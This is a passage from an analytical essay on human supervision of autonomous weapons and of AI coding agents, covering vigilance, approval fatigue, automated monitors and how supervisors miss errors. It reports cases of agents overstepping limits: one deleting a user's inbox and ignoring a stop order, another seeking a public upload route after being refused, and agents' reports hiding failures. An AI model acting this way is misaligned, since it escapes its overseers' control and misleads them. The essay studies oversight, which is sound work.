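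Certification also needs a lot of evidence. If human crews wrongly engage one target in 1,000, a weapon would have to complete about 3,000 realistic engagements without an error before testers could say with 95% confidence that it does better. Patriot had only 11 engagements in 2003. Simulations can provide enough engagements, but only for situations that somebody has thought of, and Cummings conceded that engineers didn't know how to test learning systems for unforeseen ones.

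Control also failed at the earlier stages in 2003. Designers set the criteria that made a descending Tornado look like a missile, and commanders devised the standby rule that an ordinary order defeated. Article 36, the British group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", takes the opposite view of where control belongs. Its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) argues that control matters most when someone uses the weapon, and that the task at earlier stages is to make such control possible.

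Even so, correcting a design has a great advantage over relying on a crew, which has to renew its vigilance on every watch. Tighter criteria would have protected every friendly jet near every Patriot battery, day and night.

### Nobody needs to be watching

The fourth position accepts weapons that are off the loop. Its holders would say:

1. Armed forces already use weapons that nobody can call back, such as long-range artillery shells and anti-tank mines, and these aren't wrong in themselves.
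2. A person who understands a weapon, and decides where, when and against what it will work, controls it.
3. People in combat make many errors, and live supervision adds errors of its own.
4. Some weapons with no live supervisor are therefore permissible, and may do less harm than supervised ones.

Plenty of historical evidence supports the first premise. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) traces American weapons with autonomous functions back eight decades, and its examples include a radar-guided glide bomb that attacked ships in 1945.

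Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, develops the second. Wood distinguishes the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that people need to be only in the policy loop. For example, an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and ground vibration can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, so a responsible user keeps it away from farms and building sites, or sends it out at night when farmers aren't working. The weapon then carries out the user's will even though nobody can stop it. Wood calls the demand for control over each individual attack a "ban in disguise", because it would rule out missile defences that few people object to.

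A person can have control in this sense and still make terrible decisions. On Wood's account, someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun but is grossly negligent. Proving that a weapon is under control therefore doesn't prove that anyone should use it, and Wood says the argument isn't a positive case for such weapons. Wood also assumes competent users who act in good faith, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

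Wood also writes that missile defences often don't require a human in or on the loop, but Boulanin and colleagues reported in 2020 that all existing autonomous weapons operated under direct human supervision. If that was right, these defences built up part of their good record under human supervision.

Heller, a professor of international law at Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, and that no such soldier exists. In one study Heller cites, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they couldn't identify as combatants. In another, 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16% more likely to shoot at the wrong target.

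The most relevant experiment tested trained officers from a ship's air defence team, who judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. They neglected how common each kind of aircraft was and how reliable their sources were, and gave more weight to evidence that supported a conclusion they had already reached. Experienced officers showed these biases as much as trainees did.

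Heller thinks a supervisor must either stay constantly vigilant, which is impractical, or jump suddenly from idleness to intense effort, which makes mistakes more likely. Like Cummings, Heller would rather rely on certification and on the people who program and activate the weapon in "the cooler moments before combat begins".

These studies show that people are bad at monitoring, but not that a weapon makes fewer errors. Showing that would require the weapon's error rate in the same conditions, which armed forces seldom publish. Heller predicts that machines will eventually follow the law better than soldiers do. That may well prove true, but it can't settle whether to leave a particular weapon unsupervised now.

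A better argument for unsupervised weapons is that a force that admits nobody is watching a weapon has to set limits strict enough for it to operate unsupervised. Having a supervisor, even a bored one, may tempt the force to set looser limits.

### Compared with what?

No one can supervise perfectly, so the lack of a perfect supervisor is no reason to ban a weapon. But a government that answers every concern by pointing to the human on the loop is assuming nearly perfect supervision, and the vigilance evidence is a fair objection to that assumption.

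Manual fire is a more realistic comparison, and its record is poor too. Cummings describes how two American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq in 1994 mistook two Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

For missile defence, having no weapon may be the worst choice. Suppose, using invented figures, that an enemy fires 100 missiles at a base during a war, and each one that gets through kills five people. An automatic battery left alone stops 90 missiles and hits four friendly aircraft. A supervisor vetoes half of the mistaken shots at friendly aircraft but also wrongly lets two more missiles through. A crew that must approve every shot is slower and stops only 60 missiles, but it hits only one friendly aircraft. A military jet carries two people and an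 airliner 150.

| Arrangement | Expected deaths if only military jets are at risk | Expected deaths if one wrong target in four is an airliner |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon | 500 | 500 |
| In the loop | 202 | 239 |
| On the loop, with a veto that fails half the time | 64 | 138 |
| Off the loop | 58 | 206 |

When only military jets are at risk, the supervisor's wrong vetoes lead to slightly more deaths than the correct ones prevent. Near an airport, the same mediocre supervisor saves 68 lives. A veto can therefore be well worth having even if it fails half the time. Its value depends as much on what the weapon might hit by mistake as on the supervisor's alertness.

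The table assumes that the battery faces a real attack. In a year with no missile attacks, nobody dies for lack of the weapon, and every wrong engagement does harm without any lives saved to offset it. This is a reason to keep automatic fire switched off when no attack is likely.

### Does a weak veto encourage riskier use?

The calculation also assumes that commanders would use the weapon in the same way with or without a supervisor. If they trust the veto, they may put the weapon in places where it makes more mistakes. When a supervisor stops a share *v* of wrong engagements, the benefit disappears once the weapon begins

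1 ÷ (1 − v)

times as many of them. A veto that works 46% of the time, the figure for 100 seconds in the earlier illustration, can absorb an 85% increase in errors. The 20-second veto works 13% of the time, and an increase of about 15% cancels it out.

The Pentagon waives senior review for many supervised defensive weapons, which suggests that weapons face looser rules when they are supervised. The waiver doesn't prove that commanders use these weapons more dangerously, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do. Article 36 supports giving operators a way to deactivate these weapons but warns against treating such mechanisms as "a solution in themselves".

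A supporter of the veto can fairly reply that overconfidence is a fault in the rules, which can be changed while keeping the supervisor. A force could assess each weapon as if nobody were watching it. If the risk is acceptable, any protection the supervisor adds is extra. If it isn't, the force would have to show in realistic trials how often its crews stop wrong engagements late in a watch, and credit the supervisor with only that much protection. A ship's gun that fires only at objects moving at missile speed over an empty sea might pass the first assessment. A missile battery in automatic mode near an airport probably wouldn't, so it would need the trials.

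### Missiles and people

A supervisor's attention fades in much the same way whatever the weapon targets. If anything, defensive posts are worse for vigilance, because they are often quiet for months and leave only seconds to act. A munition that targets soldiers on foot might give its supervisor more time, as long as the radio link holds.

The two kinds of weapon differ more in what protects people when the veto fails. Schraagen explains in *Bounded Autonomy* that ship defence guns such as the Phalanx attack anything whose speed and angle of approach fall within limits that operators have set. They would destroy a friendly object that met those criteria, but very few friendly objects fly at a ship the way a missile does.

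People have no such signature. A soldier who has just surrendered looks to many sensors much like one who is about to shoot, and a civilian may carry a rifle to guard a herd. A weapon that targets people therefore depends more on a human to catch its mistakes, so vigilance limits are a stronger argument against it.

Heller would dispute this, because he thinks identifying combatants and recognising surrender are mostly object recognition, which machines do well and will do better. His view is most plausible for uniformed troops in open country. He concedes that some cases, such as children playing with realistic toy guns, need human understanding, but doubts that a frightened, exhausted soldier would get those right either.

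The campaign against weapons that target people rests mainly on grounds other than vigilance limits. Article 36 argues that these weapons reduce people to objects for a sensor to detect, which would be just as true if the supervisor's attention never lapsed. The vigilance evidence does weaken one common defence of these weapons, that somebody can always step in. Boulanin and colleagues add that a veto is also the last chance for mercy. A soldier may choose not to shoot a legitimate target, but with an autonomous weapon that choice is possible only if a supervisor has the time and means to make it.

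Defensive weapons aren't a safe category either. Air defence crews killed everyone on Iran Air 655 and on Ukraine International Airlines flight 752. Article 36's *Targeting People* (2019) accepts that a ban on targeting people would leave many dangers untouched. A better test is whether anything the weapon must not hit could match its target profile where it operates. A missile battery may pass that test in a desert but fail it beside a civilian air route.

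### Errors nobody planned for

Planners can prepare for known kinds of error. Patriot crews had seen false missile tracks before the 2003 invasion, and any air force knows that transponders break. Planners could have prepared for both, and their failure to do so is an argument for better planning.

Planners couldn't have known which jet's transponder would fail on which night. Rules can address the general problem, for instance by forbidding automatic fire along the routes friendly aircraft use to fly home. But strict rules leave gaps that real missiles can get through, so planners will always accept some risk, and the human veto is meant to reduce the risk that remains. Just Security admits that no testing regime can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts.

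The veto doesn't protect against every surprise, though, because a supervisor can stop only an error they can notice. Nobody had planned for the misaligned launcher near Tehran, but flight 752's steady climb might still have revealed that it was an airliner. The false track that led to the F/A-18's destruction looked convincing, so even an alert person had few signs of an error to notice.

Planning works best on mistakes that have happened before, even if they are invisible on the screen, while a veto works best on new mistakes that look absurd to a human but that the machine does not detect. Errors that are both new and convincing to the human will get past both, and the only protection against those is to limit the damage the weapon can do before somebody finds out, by capping the shots it can fire without a new order.

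### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and those responsible for it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

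A weapons supervisor could easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for other people's decisions. The force can show that the stop button worked and that a qualified person was sitting beside it. The roles of the designer who allowed three seconds for a veto and the commander who ordered the 14-hour watch are harder to see.

The Patriot cases only partly fit what Elish describes. The Army board came close to it when it wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the missiles within seconds. But Central Command declined to punish anyone, and the RAF's board attributed the Tornado's loss to a wide range of causes. Inquiries that look at the whole system can avoid putting the blame mainly on the operator.

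Conversely, Boulanin and colleagues describe a "moral buffer", in which users pass responsibility to the machine and feel less answerable for what it does. A supervisor could leave the decision to the computer before the shot and still take the blame for it afterwards.

Holland Michel's standard of mindfulness could make the unfairness worse. Investigators would ask whether the user was attentive and whether they trusted the AI uncritically. Those are reasonable questions about someone who had ten minutes and a clear display. After a long, quiet night, the user's attention will often have lapsed, as most people's would, and investigators applying the standard would then blame the user personally for a predictable failure of the job.

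An inquiry could instead put other trained crews through a simulation of the same watch. If eight crews in ten also missed the error, the cause was probably the design or the schedule. If only one did, the operator bears more responsibility. Crews who know they are being tested are likely to be more alert than usual, so a high failure rate among them would be strong evidence in the operator's favour.

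Heller thinks critics overstate the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, because people still decide how to program it and when to activate it. Trabucco's "many hands" problem complicates this, since dozens of people shape a weapon and each can blame the others. The United States protects manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents, and Cummings would start by ending that protection for autonomous weapons.

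Deterrence, as well as fairness, is a reason to hold commanders and manufacturers responsible and not only the operator. Punishing an operator for a lapse in attention does little to prevent the next one, because such lapses are involuntary. The threat of blame is more likely to influence commanders, who decide how long a watch lasts, and manufacturers, who design the display.

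## Does the same problem arise when people supervise AI agents?

People who supervise AI agents miss errors for some of the same reasons as weapons crews, but they usually have more time and can more often repair the damage. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task, act through software tools, check the result and repeat. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software while a person approves each step, watches, or does something else. Supervising an agent left running for hours is most like supervising an autonomous weapon.

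### From approving to walking away

For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, which put the user in the loop. A user who turns off the prompts but stays ready to interrupt is on the loop, and one who lets the agent work unattended overnight is out of the loop.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a second program checks each action and blocks the risky ones. The company's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who keeps three or four such sessions open at once and checks in when necessary.

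Terms from the weapons debate have spread to AI agents too. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" from a 2013 report on British weapons to its use as a general principle for AI.

A person who notices an agent's mistake may still be unable to stop it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. She completed the first four steps of a veto but failed at the fifth, because software doesn't necessarily enforce plain-language instructions.

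### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every action were safe.

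A controlled test by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may reflect who reached 50 prompts, because people who click quickly get there sooner. The testers also were not risking their own projects, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison, since its auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

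People did much better in an informal browser game, where they approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock, than in Anthropic's test. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 of the players' decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to expect them, whereas Anthropic's test had one planted command. The prevalence effect would predict better detection in the game, although the two tasks differed in other ways. Players missed only 12% of the obviously destructive commands. But they approved one harmless-looking command 65% of the time, even though the agent's log just above it showed that the command would send data to an outside server.

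The wording of an approval prompt can make checking it almost pointless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 of these, users had told the agent to go ahead without asking, and in 31 the prompt lacked information they needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code is inside it, so even a more alert user would have to open the script to know what they were approving.

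People can also approve the wrong things long before they get tired. In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Those who had to decide on every action spent under two and a half minutes deciding in total, yet they approved 40% of the seven. Some of these approvals were arguably reasonable, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly 90% of this group allowed. But they also approved 32% of the other six, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting a work file.

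Another group wrote rules in advance for whether the assistant could spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. They mostly chose "ask me", and so saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18. But they let more of the unrequested actions through, about 60%, mostly by approving them when asked. Seeing fewer prompts didn't make people more careful, at least over one short session. Participants in every group said they felt highly in control.

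### What experienced users do instead

Experience seems to change how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns, up from 5% among people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

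Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving steps to active monitoring. That is plausible, but people who have turned off approvals can only object by interrupting, so interruptions would probably rise even if they weren't more attentive. People most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't show how many harmful actions people failed to interrupt.

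The agent also stopped to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. A missile battery in automatic mode doesn't do this, although designers could in principle make a weapon hold fire and prompt its operator when its classification is uncertain. But an agent's questions don't help with confident mistakes, because it asks only when it has some sign that it may be wrong.

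### Feeling vigilant and being vigilant

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how people miss an agent's errors. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several said they checked less once a system had proved reliable, or when little was at stake. Some did this deliberately, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One said that finding a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

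The researchers then had 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, visibly broken for another and silently flawed for the third. The visibly broken code failed an automatic test, and a comment explained the fault. The silently flawed code passed the test but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run their own examples or question the agent.

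Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent flaws with a recorded outcome (39%). The rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions turned out. It also ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which flaws the researchers chose.

Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they caught the flaws. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for their confidence that the code met every requirement. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent flaw and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they caught.

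Nor had most of them simply waved the code through.

| How far the participant got | Silent flaws (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the flaw | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the flaw | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Participants most often missed an error because they checked the agent's work in a way that didn't expose it. In one task, the agent's code for totaling a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the error but didn't understand what it meant. Like the Patriot crews of 2003, most of these people were paying attention to the task but failed to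 notice or understand the error.

Smart glasses tracked participants' eyes, and a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing, but neither reliably showed whether someone was about to miss a flaw. Across all participants, those who succeeded moved their eyes less, but part of this pattern reversed among the 16 who caught one flaw and missed the other. The watch data didn't differ between hits and misses. These results make it seem less likely that a commander could use sensors to check whether a supervisor is really evaluating a track, though sensors might still detect one who has fallen asleep.

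The activity logs were more useful. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the flaw and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also went without typing for a larger share of the time (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time may be a result of catching the flaw, since people then had to fix it.

A visible failure may sharpen attention only briefly. When a silent flaw came in the task immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because only six people contributed to the second figure. If the pattern holds, a visible failure early in a deployment would do little to keep a weapons crew attentive months later.

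The tasks lasted minutes, so the study doesn't measure the vigilance decrement. Participants missed most of the silent flaws even though two of every three solutions were faulty, which should have made them far more suspicious than a crew whose weapon errs once in 1,000 engagements.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that someone who delegates work to an agent practises less, thinks less critically about the results and gradually loses the skills needed to catch its mistakes. This extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to AI agents.

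This position paper draws on other people's research. Some of that research reports lost skills and weaker critical thinking among heavy AI users. In one study, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. In another, people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. The paper also cites developers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged.

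This evidence supports the claim that people often oversee agents badly more strongly than the claim that overseeing makes them worse at it over time. The developers' shortcuts are evidence of how they work now, but not of how well they checked code a year earlier, and the brain study was about writing essays. A direct test would follow the same supervisors for months and compare how many planted errors they caught with how many were caught by similar people who did the work themselves.

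The results from the 36 programmers are slight evidence against a strong version of the claim. Those with more experience of delegating to agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent flaws. Python beginners fixed 17% of these flaws, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. If long use of agents weakens Python skill, oversight should eventually suffer, but the study didn't follow the programmers for long enough to show this.

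Mitchell and colleagues also conjecture a feedback loop. Developers often train models on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training could produce agents whose work is harder to question. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't measure it. A fairly easy precaution would be to keep approvals given late in a long session out of the training data.

The paper answers three objections:

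- *People will adapt, as they did to search engines.* It replies that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first point is sound. The second is less certain, because the programmers' catch rate nearly doubled after one round of feedback, though practice and the choice of tasks may explain some of that.
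- *Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.* The authors partly agree, but reply that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom read them closely, and that no display cures the fatigue of a long session. The browser game supports them, since most players ignored a warning in plain view.
- *Better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary.* They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences relies on the same judgement that may be weakening.

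The reply to the third objection is right about present systems. But less supervision can make sense even if an agent isn't perfect. Checking takes time and effort, and people might reasonably stop checking an agent whose remaining errors are rare and easy to reverse.

### A stream of prompts and a long silence

Someone who answers hundreds of prompts a day from AI agents is overloaded, whereas the supervisor of a quiet missile battery has too little to do. Answering prompts is more like screening baggage, because the work can't continue until the person decides. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. More staff or fewer prompts might reduce that overload, but they wouldn't relieve the boredom of supervising a quiet system.

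| | Approving prompts | Agent running for hours | Missile battery in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Dozens or hundreds a day | Few, perhaps none | A few in a whole war |
| If the person does nothing | The agent waits | The agent carries on | The weapon fires |
| Likeliest failure | Approving by habit | Not looking | Not looking, or believing the label |

An agent that runs for hours resembles the battery because both act unless a person objects. Such runs were unusual in early 2026, when the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and only one in 1,000 exceeded roughly 45 minutes. By August, Anthropic was describing customers whose research agents worked overnight and had results ready for review in the morning.

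Few people watch an agent continuously, so their chance of catching an error depends on when they check. Suppose an engineer checks each session every 20 minutes, and a mistaken deletion takes ten seconds. The chance that a check falls within those ten seconds is under 1%. If the damage builds up over five minutes, the chance rises to 25%. These odds are the same even if the engineer is fully alert at every check. When an error takes only seconds, the engineer has too little time to veto it, as with a ship defence gun.

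### Why an agent's mistakes are usually easier to contain

The greatest advantage is that people can often undo what an agent has done. Anthropic used its own model to classify a sample of nearly a million agent actions, and only 0.8% were rated irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The model had incomplete information about what happened after each action. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions overnight would take about four irreversible ones. If it had to ask for approval only for those four, its user could consider each one carefully.

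Such a scheme relies on software to recognise which actions are irreversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. The ability to undo an action also helps only if someone notices the mistake, and an unnoticed flaw in billing code can overcharge customers for months.

An agent can usually wait as well. If nobody answers a prompt overnight, the user loses some hours of work, whereas a battery that waits may lose the base it defends. But an agent that is refused permission often looks for another way to do the task, which a weapon that somebody has stopped doesn't normally do. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked that attempt.

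Logs let people review an agent's work later, without time pressure. Developers can also use them to estimate how often supervision fails, which they can't do from the public record of shootdowns. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that users hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These aren't rates for all sessions, and people may choose different modes for different work. Reviewers also need the raw record of actions because agents' own reports can conceal failures, as they did in research cited by Mitchell and colleagues.

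Reid and colleagues point out that a program can check code automatically and that coding errors tend to surface quickly, while checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. A weapons crew has no test to run on a radar track before firing. But a test can give false reassurance. One programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* assumed the solution was correct because it passed the test, despite having been told that the test was incomplete.

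AI agents have so far made mistakes often enough for people to learn to recognize them. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though many of those rejections must reflect a change of mind or a matter of taste rather than an error in the plan. Weapons crews seldom get the chance to learn from frequent mistakes, so they could well catch a smaller share of errors than people do in studies of agents.

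### Which lessons carry over

Whether people catch planted errors is a much better measure of their supervision than how confident they are. Planted errors are also far easier to use with agents than with weapons, because a fake prompt like the one the 1,053 testers saw can't run anything dangerous.

A second check helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Auto mode missed 116 of the planted commands, and the testers caught only six of those (5%), compared with 13.6% of all the planted commands. Adding the testers to auto mode would therefore have raised the total caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Asking an agent to check its own code has a similar weakness, as does seating a second operator at the same display.

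A second computer may not be able to replace a weapons supervisor as easily. The program behind auto mode can compare a proposed command with the user's request, but a missile battery has no such request to check a track against.

A sandbox limits an AI agent as restrictions on targets or area limit a weapon. It confines the agent to files and networks where it can do little damage, whether or not anybody is paying attention. People also seem to engage more with a plan than with its individual steps, which supports putting more human judgement before the work starts.

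Limits on watch length apply less well to supervising AI agents, because when an agent can wait, its supervisor can review the important decisions later, while alert. That advantage disappears when agents do urgent work, such as responding to a cyberattack, where waiting for approval does harm. As agents improve, their errors will become rarer and their users will have less reason to check their work, so supervising them may come to resemble supervising autonomous weapons more closely.
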